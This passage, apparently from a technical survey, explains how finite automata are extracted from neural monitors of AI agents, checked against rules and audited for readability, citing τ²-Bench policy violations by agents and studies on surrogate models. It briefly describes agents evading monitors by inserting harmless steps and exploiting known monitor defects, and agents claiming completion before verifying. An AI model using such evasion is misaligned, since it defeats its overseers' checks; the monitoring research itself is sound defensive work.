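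A program can find every state a DFA can reach by following all the arrows from the start state, then from each new state, until it finds no more. The work grows in proportion to the number of arrows, yet the result covers runs of every length. In the toy monitor for the three-failures rule, the search first reaches Alarm after three steps, so the monitor can raise an alert, but never before the third step. Because Clear has an arrow back to itself, a run can also go on forever without an alert.

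A similar search compares two versions of a monitor. The program feeds the same symbols to both DFAs and tracks the pair of states they are in. Suppose a developer changes the toy monitor so that it alerts after two failures in a row. Two failures then lead to a pair in which the old version accepts and the new one rejects, so 00 is the shortest run on which they differ. If the program marks every pair with different verdicts as accepting, the pairs form a new DFA that accepts exactly the runs on which the versions differ.

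In this example, the program can reach only six pairs. None of them has the old version rejecting and the new one accepting, which proves that the new version keeps every alert the old one raises.

### Running a rule alongside the monitor

The automaton of pairs is called a product, and it can also check a monitor against a rule. An auditor writes the rule as a small DFA, runs it alongside the monitor, and searches for a pair of states that breaks the rule. This is a simple form of model checking, in which a program tests every possible behaviour of a finite model. Rules are often first written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time such as "no refund before a return", and standard software translates them into automata.

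Suppose an operator wants the toy monitor to accept every run that ends in two successes, because the agent has then recovered. The rule's DFA needs three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, for zero, one, and two or more successes at the end of the run. The monitor breaks the rule if it is in Alarm while the rule's DFA is in state 2.

| Monitor state, successes at the end | On 0, go to | On 1, go to | Rule |
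|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 0 (start) | One, 0 | Clear, 1 | kept |
| Clear, 1 | One, 0 | Clear, 2 | kept |
| Clear, 2 | One, 0 | Clear, 2 | kept |
| One, 0 | Two, 0 | Clear, 1 | kept |
| Two, 0 | Alarm, 0 | Clear, 1 | kept |
| Alarm, 0 | Alarm, 0 | Alarm, 1 | kept |
| Alarm, 1 | Alarm, 0 | Alarm, 2 | kept |
| Alarm, 2 | Alarm, 0 | Alarm, 2 | broken |

The search reaches 8 of the 12 possible pairs, and one of those 8 breaks the rule. The shortest run that reaches that pair is 00011, which gives the operator a concrete counterexample. If the search had reached no pair that breaks the rule, the rule would hold for runs of every length.

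A monitor with m states and a rule with k states form at most m × k state pairs. Checking five ten-state rules one at a time against a 14-state DFA monitor produces at most 700 pairs. Checking all five in a single product could produce 1.4 million, so it is better to check them separately.

### Five rules for retail agents

Huang and colleagues used product automata to audit customer-service agents in the retail part of τ²-Bench. They took one of their DFAs for this benchmark and 359 recorded runs, 265 successful and 94 failed. They read the failed runs, wrote five rules based on the shop's policies and tools, and settled the definitions before counting violations.

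The DFA's event symbols do not identify individual tools, so Huang and colleagues labelled its arrows with facts from the recorded tool calls, such as which order a call concerned and whether the shop's software accepted it. The products had between 28 and 364 reachable pairs, and a violation was reachable for every rule.

| Rule | Successful runs that broke it (of 265) | Failed runs that broke it (of 94) |
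|---|---|---|
| the order's status allows the operation | 12 | 11 |
| replacement lists match in length, and a modification changes the item | 3 | 4 |
| the quantity does not exceed the quantity in the order | 0 | 1 |
| the replacement is an available variant of the same product | 1 | 1 |
| the refund goes to the original payment method or the customer's gift card | 6 | 3 |
| at least one of the five | 21 | 19 |

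A reachable violation in the product does not prove that any agent broke the rule, because the DFA can join parts of different runs. Suppose one agent returns an order and then enters state 5, while another passes through state 5 and then exchanges an unreturned order. The DFA then contains a path in which an agent returns an order and then exchanges it, although neither agent did so. Huang and colleagues therefore confirmed every violation on the original record before counting it.

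The 21 successful runs are the most useful finding, because a check of only the final outcome would have passed them. In five of them, the shop's software never rejected the agent's calls, which shows that it does not enforce all of the written policy. The 19 failed runs are weaker evidence of how common violations are, because the rules came from reading those same failures.

A rule violation does not always explain a failure, as one pair of runs shows. A customer wanted to return two items from an order and exchange a pair of boots from the same order, and preferred the exchange if only one was possible. The shop allows either operation only while the order's status is "delivered", and accepting one changes the status. One agent made the return first, so the shop refused the exchange and the task failed. The other made the exchange first, so the shop refused the return, but the task succeeded.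 Both agents broke the order-status rule in the same DFA state. The failure came from the sequence of the two requests, which the rule automaton records but the DFA's risk state does not.

The DFA contributed little to the violation counts. A violation counted only if the records confirmed it, so running the five rule automata directly on the 359 records would have found the same violations. The audit also cannot show whether a result about the DFA holds for the GRU, because it examines what the agents did, not when the GRU raises alerts.

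### Using a rule to refine the risk

A rule can also separate histories that the DFA groups together. Huang and colleagues sorted the event symbols for τ²-Bench by hand into reads, writes and others, and added the rule that an agent must read something between any two writes. The product of the DFA and the rule splits each DFA state by the rule's status. Splitting one state, which has a 14% risk in the DFA, produced three quite different risks.

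| Status of the rule | Visits in the calibration runs | Risk of failure within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| ready for a write | 283 | 10% |
| waiting for a read | 53 | 16% |
| already broken | 69 | 31% |

Using the refined risks raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.457 to 0.510. This gain comes from a single trained model. Both figures leave out the last step of each run, so they are lower than those for the same benchmark in the earlier comparison with the GRU. On TerminalBench, three similar rules, such as one against two format warnings in a row, raised the area by at most 0.017.

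If one also records how often runs take each arrow, the product gives an estimate of the probability that a run will break the rule. For the read-before-write rule, the estimate was 15.2%, and 16.1% of the test runs broke the rule. Across the six rules that Huang and colleagues tried on the two benchmarks, the estimates were within about one percentage point of the observed rates.

Such a rule applies to symbols, which do not always match what the actions do. In one recorded violation, the two "writes" were a phone restart and a picture-message check, which has the same symbol as the restart but changes nothing. Between them, the agent switched mobile data and enabled roaming, which both change settings but whose symbols do not count as writes. The agent broke the rule about symbols, but it is hard to say that it broke a rule about reading and writing.

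### From the automaton to the network

Suppose that a DFA and a network disagree on a random sequence with a probability of at most ε, and that a search has proved that the DFA never breaks a certain rule about verdicts. If the network breaks the rule on some sequence, the DFA must disagree with it there, because the DFA's verdict keeps the rule. The network therefore breaks the rule with a probability of at most ε. Mayr and colleagues prove this for DFAs learned from random samples, where the conclusion has the same risk δ of being wrong as the sample.

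The bound covers only sequences drawn from the same distribution. The network that misses three failures after 40 successes almost never breaks the three-failures rule on random runs, but anyone who knows about the defect can evade the monitor every time.

Even on random sequences, the bound can be weak when the rule concerns a rare situation. If ε is 1% and the situation arises in 2% of runs, the network could break the rule in half of those runs. If it arises in fewer than 1% of runs, the network could break the rule every time and still be within the bound.

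In PrefixGuard, the DFA's alert states covered 91% of the GRU's alerts on SkillsBench at a horizon of three steps. Even if a search proved that the DFA never alerts while an agent is only reading files, up to 9% of the GRU's alerts could still occur then. The rule must also concern something both models produce, such as alerts, so a rule about how the DFA moves between its states can't be applied to the GRU, which doesn't have those states.

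When the search finds a violation instead, the auditor has to run the network on the same sequence. If the network gives the same verdict as the DFA, the violation is certain, whatever ε is. If not, the violation is spurious, meaning it exists only in the DFA.

Mayr and colleagues ran into this problem with their cruise-control LSTM. The rule was that a driver can brake only after accelerating, with no other braking in between. They ran five extractions for each tolerance, with a limit of 200 seconds. For comparison, they learned the set of violations without building a DFA of the network.

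| Tolerance ε | Extractions finished | Extracted DFAs that break the rule | Average extraction time | Average time to learn the violations directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 of 5 | 3 | 68 s | 0.004 s |
| 0.001 | 3 of 5 | 2 | 135 s | 0.075 s |
| 0.0001 | 0 of 5 | none | none | 0.5 s |

Five of the extracted DFAs broke the rule, but the network rejected every violating sequence that the model checker found in them. Mayr and colleagues also tried two million random sequences for each of these DFAs and found none on which the network also broke the rule. The direct method found no violations in any run. An auditor who trusted the DFAs would have reported a fault that the network probably does not have.

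### Learning only the violations

The direct method comes from Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*. It applies L* to the set of sequences that the network accepts and the rule forbids. To answer a membership query, a program runs the network on the sequence, checks the sequence against the rule, and says yes if the network accepts it and the rule forbids it. Random testing replaces the equivalence query, as in ordinary extraction. There are two possible results:

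- **An empty automaton**, which accepts nothing. If it passes the random test, the network breaks the rule with a probability of at most ε, with the usual risk δ of error.
- **A non-empty automaton.** The network certainly breaks the rule, because L* creates an accepting state only after a membership query has found a real violation. The automaton then describes the violations, though only approximately.

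The rule does not have to be a DFA, since the program only needs to check individual sequences. Mayr and colleagues used this to test whether networks accept only balanced brackets, a rule that no DFA can express. The rule can even be another network. Mayr and colleagues trained one LSTM on Tomita's grammar 5 and another on part of that language. Both networks passed the check for accepting only strings from grammar 5, but the automaton of their differences was not empty. Further inspection showed that the second network rejected the empty string.

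An empty result gives the same guarantee as testing the network against the rule on random sequences, without learning an automaton. Hypotheses in L* only grow, and the smallest empty automaton has one state, so an empty final result means that the first hypothesis passed its random test. This also explains why the method was fast on the cruise control.

The method can still be useful where extraction fails. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise a pattern in human DNA, and every attempt to extract a DFA from it timed out. Checking one rule took five seconds with 600 sequences, and about 14 minutes with 106,000 sequences and a tolerance of 0.0001.

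The check can also miss a fault by chance. Mayr and colleagues ran it five times for each setting on an LSTM that was 99.6% accurate at matching two types of bracket. At least three of the five runs finished within the time limit, and one found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepts. An auditor who ran the check only once could easily have missed this fault.

Learning an automaton matters most when the network violates the property being checked. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on 4,856 normal logs from a distributed file system and used it as a monitor, which classified a log as abnormal if the network gave it too low a probability. On a test set of 33,600 samples, the monitor never classified an abnormal log as normal. But 13 of the 29 message types never occurred in the training logs, so the monitor should classify any log that contains one of them as abnormal.

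L* found a violation within about six seconds on average, and took another eight or nine minutes to finish the automaton. The automaton showed that the monitor can classify a log as normal even though one of its first two messages is of a type that never occurred in training. Evaluation on the test set had not revealed this. The check does not establish whether the file system would ever produce such a log.

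### Letting the rule guide the extraction

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, keep an automaton of the network but refine it only as far as the rule requires. Their rule is a DFA that accepts every sequence the network may accept. The method works as follows:

1. Take the current hypothesis from L* and use a product to search for a sequence that it accepts and the rule forbids.
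2. If there is one, run the network on it. If the network accepts it too, report a violation and stop. Otherwise, return the sequence to L* as a counterexample and go back to step 1.
3. If there is none, test on random sequences whether the network accepts anything that the hypothesis rejects.
4. If the test finds such a sequence, return it to L* and go back to step 1. If not, report that the rule holds, with a guarantee of the same kind as from random testing.

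Step 2 replays every suspected violation on the network, so the method never reports a spurious one. Step 3 only has to check that the hypothesis accepts every string the network accepts. The hypothesis may also accept strings the network rejects, as long as they satisfy the rule.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested the method on 30 LSTMs that had learned random languages of up to 30 states. They checked 138 rules in total, with a limit of ten minutes per check, and compared the method with random testing and with extracting a DFA first and then checking it.

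| Method | Average time | Checks that found a violation | Average length of the violating sequence | Average number of membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction first, then checking | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Extraction guided by the rule | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting the full DFA before checking it was by far the worst approach. The automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 when the rule guided the extraction, and checking them found about a quarter as many violations. Random testing found the most violations, so an auditor who only wants to know whether a network breaks a rule may not need an automaton.

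But it is hard to tell what went wrong from a violation of 111 symbols. The guided method found much shorter violations, and its automata could sometimes be used to extend them to families of violations. In the violating sequence abcee, for example, the symbols abce formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted the sequence every time. They found such loops for 81 of the 109 violations. A loop suggests a systematic fault, which a developer can investigate more easily than a single misclassified string.

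The results also depend on where the random sequences in step 3 come from. In a separate comparison with a five-minute limit, the guided method found 94 violations with symbols drawn at random and 109 with sequences generated from the current hypothesis. A search that favoured sequences for which the network's output was uncertain found only 30.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also checked seven LSTMs trained to recognise chains of contact between people, of the kind used to trace infections. Two people could be neighbours in a chain only if they had met. The networks were about 99% accurate, but all seven violated this rule. The guided method found violations two symbols long in less than half a second on average, using automata with only two states. When a DFA was extracted first, finding violations of the same length took almost 11 minutes on average.

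### Inputs chosen to evade the monitor

Khmelnitsky and colleagues can include some chosen inputs in the rule they check. They take a sequence that the network classifies correctly and build a DFA that accepts every sequence within a small number of changes of it. The rule requires the network to classify all these sequences the same way. In two of their experiments, on a communication protocol and a web shop, the permitted change was to insert a symbol that has no effect. An agent trying to evade a monitor could similarly add harmless steps between suspicious ones.

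All the networks in these experiments passed, but they had learned simple languages with 100% accuracy. The certificate is probabilistic, so a few harmful variants could remain. It also depends on testing variants of the original sequence. Randomly chosen sequences would almost never include such variants, so a low violation rate across all sequences would mean very little.

Verifying the network directly avoids the gap between it and the automaton. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every update preserves. A suitable invariant lets them replace the recurrent network with a simpler, non-recurrent problem for which verification tools already exist. They report that this is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods of verifying recurrent networks. However,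 Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out that the method checks a rule only over a fixed number of steps, whereas searching a DFA covers runs of any length.

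## Can a person read the automaton?

A program can search a DFA with thousands of states, but a person has to choose the rules the program checks and decide what a violation means. Both tasks are hard without some understanding of what the states and symbols stand for.

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes a strict standard called simulatability, which a model meets if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton adds that "reasonable" is subjective, and that simulatability may depend on either the size of the whole model or the work needed for one prediction.

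These two measures are very different for a DFA. PrefixGuard's τ²-Bench automata for a horizon of three steps have about 14 states and 16 symbols, which gives a table of 224 transitions. On TerminalBench, about 18 states and 32 symbols give 576 transitions. But an average run has only about 16 steps on τ²-Bench and 37 on TerminalBench, and each step takes one look-up. A person using the table could follow any one run in a few minutes.

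Tracing one run shows a reader where it ends, but not which other runs end in the same state. The toy monitor has only eight transitions, so a reader can see that it reaches Alarm only after three failures in a row. With 224 transitions, there are far too many combinations for most people to check without a program.

To follow even a single run by hand, a person must first know the symbols, and the network that assigns them has more than half a million weights. So, strictly speaking, a person can simulate only the last stage, from symbols to risk.

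### States and symbols without names

The toy monitor is also easy to read because its states have names such as Clear and Alarm, and its symbols stand for success and failure. In a PrefixGuard automaton, the states and symbols only have labels such as s₉ and e₅. The symbols have no preset meaning, so a reader has to work out what the recorded steps with the same symbol have in common. The reader then has to interpret each state from the sequences of symbols that lead to it, so a mistake about a symbol can carry over to the states.

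Huang and colleagues sorted the τ²-Bench symbols into reads, writes and others, but the classes were mixed. The seven read symbols include turns where the agent takes in the customer's request. The single write symbol covers replies about repairs as well as tool calls, including the picture-message check, which changes nothing.

The names also apply to only one automaton. In the τ²-Bench automaton that Huang and colleagues labelled, e₅ is the write symbol, but in their TerminalBench automaton it marks a warning about the format of the agent's output. An auditor who retrains a monitor has to interpret its states and symbols again.

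### What AI reviewers found in 500 failed runs

Huang and colleagues also examined how well a run's path through a DFA reflects what went wrong in the run. They sampled 125 failed runs from each of their four benchmarks and paired each run with its path through a DFA for H = 3. AI agents then read the logs, looked for five kinds of failure process, and recorded how each one appeared in the path.

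| Failure process | Runs | Appears as a loop | Appears as a move between states | Not separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated repair: two or more attempts leave the same problem | 119 | 65 | 51 | 3 |
| Ignored feedback: the agent repeats what it was told to correct | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool misuse: the software rejects two or more invalid calls | 23 | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Partial progress: one fix works but another goal remains unmet | 113 | 0 | 43 | 70 |
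| Unresolved exit: the agent stops or hands over with a known problem | 160 | 21 | 101 | 38 |

The reviewers found at least one of these processes, and often several, in 224 of the 500 runs. Another 129 runs had only other visible problems, and 147 did not contain enough evidence to judge.

The automata mostly captured repetition, which makes sense because an agent that repeats itself tends to produce the same symbols and return to the same states. They did much worse on partial progress, where in 70 of the 113 cases the path did not clearly separate what the agent had achieved from what was still missing. That distinction depends on the goals of the task, which a risk state does not record. The same was true of 38 of the 160 unresolved exits. In all these cases, a reader needs the log to see what went wrong.

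The review covered only failed runs, so it cannot show whether the same loops are just as common in successful ones. A reader who took a loop as a sign of failure might often be wrong. The reviewers were also AI agents with access to the logs, so the review does not test whether a person could recognise any of these processes from the graph alone. Source matching checked all 1,128 passages the agents quoted, which guards against invented evidence but not misinterpretation.

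### The same actions under different training seeds

Suppose a reader has worked out what a state means and why a run triggered a warning there. Another automaton, trained on the same data from a different random seed, may warn at a different point. Huang and colleagues give two examples, each with three seeds:

- An agent tried to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. The three automata first alerted at steps 13, 12 and 13, but in one of them the risk later declined.
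- An agent on a coding task gave the same refusal six times, although the feedback asked for exactly one executable action. Two automata alerted at step 1, and the third only when the run ended.

In the second example, two automata suggest trouble from the start of the run, and the third gives no warning in time to act. An auditor who read only one of them could easily mistake an effect of the random seed for a property of the agent. Huang and colleagues chose these examples partly for their readability, so the examples do not show how common such differences are. Training several automata and checking which warnings recur would be a sensible precaution, but the auditor would have several times as much to read.

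### How well do people read formal specifications?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the common assumption that people can understand a system's behaviour from formal rules. They looked at 25 papers that claimed such rules were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the paper's own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in capture the flag, along with a rule in temporal logic that constrained how the blue team could move. The participant had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win for blue. Participants could answer yes, or they could answer no for one of two reasons, either that some permitted plan loses or that no plan can satisfy the rule.

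On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards "yes", so they were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. This is a problem for an audit, which is meant to find the cases where something can go wrong.

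Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and the participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their scores.

The results apply only partly to automata. The participants were reading temporal logic, most had no training in it, and they had just learned the game. They also had to reason about every possible plan, which a program can do for them when the model is a DFA. Checking a single run against a formula seems to be easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues in which people did this, and accuracy was higher, although those participants already knew the logic and chose between two answers instead of three. Those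 participants also found it harder to recognise a run that broke the formula than one that satisfied it.

### How well do people read state diagrams?

Studies of statecharts are closer to the problem of reading a DFA. A statechart is a state diagram used in software design that can also include variables and conditions on its arrows. *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states* (Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments with diagrams of 10 to 25 states, about the size of PrefixGuard's automata. Participants first answered questions with the diagram in front of them, such as which state the system would reach. In the later experiments, they then returned the diagram and, without it, filled in gaps in a description of the system and solved new problems about how it works. The table gives the range of average scores across groups.

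| Participants | Systems | Questions with the diagram | Filling gaps from memory | New problems from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 233 students | cash machine, phone call | 90–97% | not tested | not tested |
| 27 students | cash machine, alarm clock | 68–95% | 44–63% | 56–74% |
| 24 professionals | digital watch | 64–75% | 78–89% | 26–37% |

The students did very well on easy diagrams, which suggests that people can learn to follow a path quickly. The professionals had a harder diagram and harder questions, and got a quarter to a third of the answers wrong even with the diagram in front of them. After it was taken away, they remembered the description well but could solve only about a third of the new problems. An auditor would normally keep the diagram, so this last figure exaggerates the difficulty. But it suggests that someone can be familiar with a state machine without being able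 to reason about it.

These diagrams were also easier to read than a learned automaton in one important way, because they described familiar devices and had meaningful labels. But participants had only 20 or 25 minutes with each diagram, while an auditor might spend days on one automaton.

Cruz-Lemus and colleagues tested whether grouping related states into a bigger one makes a large automaton easier to read. Across all five experiments, grouping slightly reduced scores on the questions answered with the diagram and had no clear effect on the tests from memory. The professionals scored higher with grouped states on both the questions with the diagram (75% against 64%) and the new problems (37% against 26%), but with 12 people per group these differences could be due to chance.

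A diagram that seems easy to understand may also be hard to use correctly. In *Comprehensibility of system models during test design*, Felderer and Herrmann (2018) asked 84 students to derive test cases from state machines and activity diagrams, which are similar to flow charts. The students found the activity diagrams easier to understand but made more mistakes with them, perhaps partly because each activity diagram needed three or four test cases and each state machine needed only one. Felderer and Herrmann also cite a survey of earlier studies in which reviewers found only 25 to 50% of the defects in the material they inspected.

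Checking whether an automaton helps readers predict what the network will do is a better test than asking them whether it is clear. Hase and Bansal used prediction tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) to compare five ways of explaining models that classify text or tables. Only two methods clearly improved people's predictions, each in only some of the tests, and users' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones would help.

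For a monitor, one could show people the DFA and a new run, ask whether the GRU will alert, then change one step and ask again. Using language models instead of human participants would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation. A language model may predict an alert correctly from the log without using the automaton, so its success would be weak evidence that the automaton is readable.

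### Replaying one run beside its record

Huang and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by using the DFA as an index to the log. They replay a run through the automaton and place the states next to the recorded actions and replies, so the reader follows only one path and can check what each symbol stood for.

They demonstrate this on two runs in which an agent had to restore a customer's picture messaging. Both agents began with the same diagnosis and topped up the customer's data allowance. One then called a tool that did not exist and went through a series of repairs. That run reached an alert state at step 13, with a risk of 0.965, and returned to it at step 19. The other run stayed in a low-risk state while the agent fixed the problem.

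The paths show where the two runs diverged but not why, because the DFA had no state for "wrong network mode". The log shows that the phone was set to the older 2G network and that only the successful agent changed the setting. Replay can still save an auditor time with a long log, but it does not help much in finding other runs that would trigger an alert, because it covers only the runs someone chooses to replay.

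### Short formulas in place of graphs

A formula can be much shorter than the automaton for the same rule. "The fifth symbol from the end must be a 1" is a single sentence, but its DFA has 32 states. Huang and colleagues wrote their six rules for τ²-Bench and TerminalBench as formulas, each with a plain English reading. One of them is

G ¬(warn ∧ X warn)

where G means "always", ¬ "not", ∧ "and", and X "at the next step". It reads "never two format warnings in a row". Another requires that the agent not claim to have completed the task before verifying it. On the test runs, 11.6% of failed runs broke that rule, compared with 2.1% of successful ones.

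These formulas are easier to grasp than a table of 576 transitions, but they are rules the researchers chose, not summaries of the DFA or the GRU. A formula that captured everything a learned automaton does might be no easier to read than the table. The experiment by Siu and colleagues also gives a reason not to trust the English version, since participants did no better with text than with symbols. Even people who write a rule can overlook an exception. Huang and colleagues had to narrow one of their five rules for retail agents after confirming that a customer may exchange an item for an identical one.

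### Explaining a single verdict

An auditor may only want to know why the automaton raised an alert on one particular run. The path seems to answer this, but Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, argue that it can mislead, because it includes every symbol whether or not it mattered. They define two kinds of explanation instead:

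- An **abductive explanation** is a minimal set of positions in the sequence whose symbols guarantee the verdict, whatever symbols stand in the other positions.
- A **contrastive explanation** is a minimal set of positions where changing the symbols can reverse the verdict.

For example, suppose the toy monitor reads 0000, four failures in a row. Either the first three failures or the last three would have been enough to cause the alert, but a person following the path would probably blame the first three, because the monitor enters Alarm at the third symbol. The alert has two abductive explanations, steps 1, 2 and 3 or steps 2, 3 and 4. It has three contrastive ones, because the run would have avoided the alert if step 2 had succeeded, if step 3 had succeeded, or if steps 1 and 4 both had.

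Every abductive explanation contains at least one position from each contrastive explanation, and vice versa. One can also score each position by the share of abductive explanations that include it. Here positions 2 and 3 score 100%, and positions 1 and 4 score 50%.

Which steps explain a verdict depends on which changes to the run are allowed. The toy monitor accepts 00100. If the run must have five steps, the success in the middle is a complete explanation, because neither side has room for three failures. If any step outside the explanation could be replaced by several steps, three failures could fit in its place, so the explanation would have to include all five positions.

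Computing one abductive explanation of a DFA's verdict is easy. A program goes through the sequence and drops each position if the remaining ones still guarantee the verdict. For n steps, m states and an alphabet of size |Σ|, the time grows at most in proportion to |Σ| · m · n², which is about 90,000 for a 20-step run with 14 states and 16 symbols. The task can be much harder when the rule is given as a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that if any number of symbols may replace a dropped one, finding even one explanation is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is very unlikely to exist. A program that explains verdicts can therefore work more easily from the DFA's long transition table, even though a person finds that table hard to read.

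Finding every explanation is harder, because their number can grow exponentially. In experiments on automata that mostly had between 10 and 2,500 states, a sequence had on average 50 abductive and 255 contrastive explanations. The cases that finished took around 20 seconds on average, but about 1,000 attempts on maze problems reached the ten-minute limit. Abductive explanations contained 11 positions on average, which is a lot for a reader to take in. Cuartas Granada and colleagues measured speed and did not test whether the explanations help people.

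For a learned monitor, these explanations still refer to symbols such as e₅, so the reader has to look up the corresponding steps in the log. The definitions also allow any symbol in the other positions, even if no agent would produce the resulting sequence, so an explanation may contain steps that matter only in impossible runs. The GRU's alert may also have a different cause from the DFA's. The reader can test this by changing the steps listed in a contrastive explanation, running the GRU on the altered sequence, and seeing whether the alert disappears.

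## Why not use the automaton in place of the network?

An auditor who has to check every explanation from the DFA against the GRU may reasonably ask why anyone should keep the GRU. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build and use a model that people can understand, rather than explain an incomprehensible one with a surrogate, a simpler model that people inspect in its place.

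### Rudin's argument

The core of the argument has four steps:

1. A surrogate that agreed with the original model everywhere could replace it, and nobody would need the original.
2. If people still need the original, the surrogate must disagree with it somewhere.
3. A surrogate that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong about the original in the other 10%, and its users may not know which cases those are.
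4. They therefore can't trust the surrogate's explanations, and so can't trust the original because of them.

Rudin adds that a surrogate may rely on different information from the original model even when their outputs match. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may not use race, and its scores could still correlate with race because race correlates with age and criminal history. A surrogate also gives developers two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

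The case for replacement also requires that an interpretable model can be about as accurate as the one it replaces. Rudin reports that this is often true when the data have meaningful features. Three short rules based on age, sex and prior offences predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin therefore suggests banning incomprehensible models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version that requires the deployer to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that few incomprehensible models would pass. A milder proposal would only require developers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

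### How well the argument fits monitors

Step 1 holds for automata, but an exact automaton may be no easier to understand than the network. For example, the exact DFA for the network that tracks 20 permissions has more than a million states. A reader might learn more from a small, imperfect automaton.

Step 3 is weaker for a monitor than for a one-off decision, because an auditor can run both models on every recorded run and see where they disagree. That leaves uncertainty about the runs nobody has tried. An auditor can also use the surrogate just to find suspicious sequences, then test them on the network. If the network makes the mistake too, the fault is real, however unreliable the surrogate. This is how L* revealed that an email classifier accepted 25.net. But finding no fault in the surrogate does not show that the network has none, so Rudin's objection still applies to anyone who uses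 a surrogate to certify a network.

The accuracy premise is harder to defend for agent monitors, because the GRU often warns earlier. On τ²-Bench with a horizon of 15 steps, Huang and colleagues found that an average of 38% of a failing run remained when the GRU first raised an alert, compared with 23% for the DFA. The thresholds may explain some of this difference, since the GRU also raised false alarms in 10.9% of successful runs and the DFA in 5.5%.

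The GRU also lets its operator adjust the alert threshold more finely. The 136 successful WebArena runs used to set the threshold had at least 135 different highest risks under the GRU, but only 3 to 23 under the DFAs. Moving the threshold can therefore change the outcome for one run at a time under the GRU, but for dozens at once under a DFA.

But an automaton sometimes ranks risk better than a network. Huang and colleagues also trained an LSTM on only the name and status of the tool used at each step. At a horizon of three steps, the DFAs ranked risk better than this LSTM on three of the four benchmarks, with areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.776 against 0.483 on WebArena. The LSTM did better on TerminalBench, with 0.489 against 0.398. Good event symbols may matter as much as the choice between a network and an automaton. But a neural network assigns those symbols, so replacing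 the GRU with the DFA would still leave part of the monitor incomprehensible.

### Learning a classifier as an automaton

An automaton that replaces the network does not have to imitate it, so developers can train it for accuracy alone. Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, did this with a system called DISC, which learns one DFA for each class:

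1. Build a tree of all prefixes in the training data.
2. Use an optimisation solver to assign each node to one of a limited number of states, for instance ten, so that the result is a valid DFA.
3. Choose the assignment with the fewest errors over all prefixes, which favours early decisions. Penalise transitions between different states, and reward reaching a state with no way out, where the decision is final.
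4. Combine the verdicts of the DFAs into a probability for each class.

The table shows how often DISC and two alternatives classified complete sequences correctly. The last column is for DFAs that maximise training accuracy without DISC's penalties.

| Dataset | What to predict | Average length | DISC | LSTM | DFAs without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | goal in a virtual home | 7.5 | 99% | 99% | 94% |
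| MIT-AR | activity from home sensors | 9.3 | 57% | 56% | 36% |
| StarCraft | type of scripted player | 14.8 | 43% | 44% | 38% |
| Crystal Island | player's goal in a game | 52.9 | 78% | 87% | 46% |
| BootCompleted | malware family | 206.0 | 59% | 65% | 69% |
| BatteryLow | malware family | 216.2 | 60% | 70% | 73% |

DISC matched the LSTM on short sequences but fell 6 to 10 points behind on long ones. On the malware datasets, the unpenalised DFAs beat both, although they were far larger than DISC's. For the home sensors, a model that ignored the order of events did best, with 66%. These results support Rudin's advice to try simple models first, but not the assumption that a small automaton will always be accurate enough. Shvo and colleagues report that DISC struggles with tasks that require counting or a large memory.

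*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) replaced the solver with gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Its model stores, for every state and symbol, a probability of moving to each state. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly these probabilities are spread. Training starts at a temperature of 1 and gradually lowers it, which pushes each set of probabilities towards a single 1 and the rest zeros. Once the probabilities are close enough to 0 or 1, the trained model behaves as a DFA, and there is no separate network that it could fail to match.

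DeepDFA recovered all seven Tomita grammars with the right number of states. On random languages of 10 to 30 states, its accuracy averaged at least 99.9% over the best five of ten runs. For the largest languages, with 30 states and three symbols, L* extraction from a trained recurrent network reached only 62% accuracy, and its automata averaged 373 states. A solver that looks for the smallest exact DFA ran out of memory. This comparison measures how well each method recovers the intended language, not how faithful the L* automata were to their networks.

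DeepDFA also tolerated some wrong labels. When Umili and Capobianco flipped 1% of the training labels, its accuracy on the random languages averaged between 94% and 99.6%, but the automata for the largest languages grew to 55 states. For one 20-state language, DeepDFA worked best when allowed at least 70 states, most of which minimisation then removed.

### Direct training on agent logs

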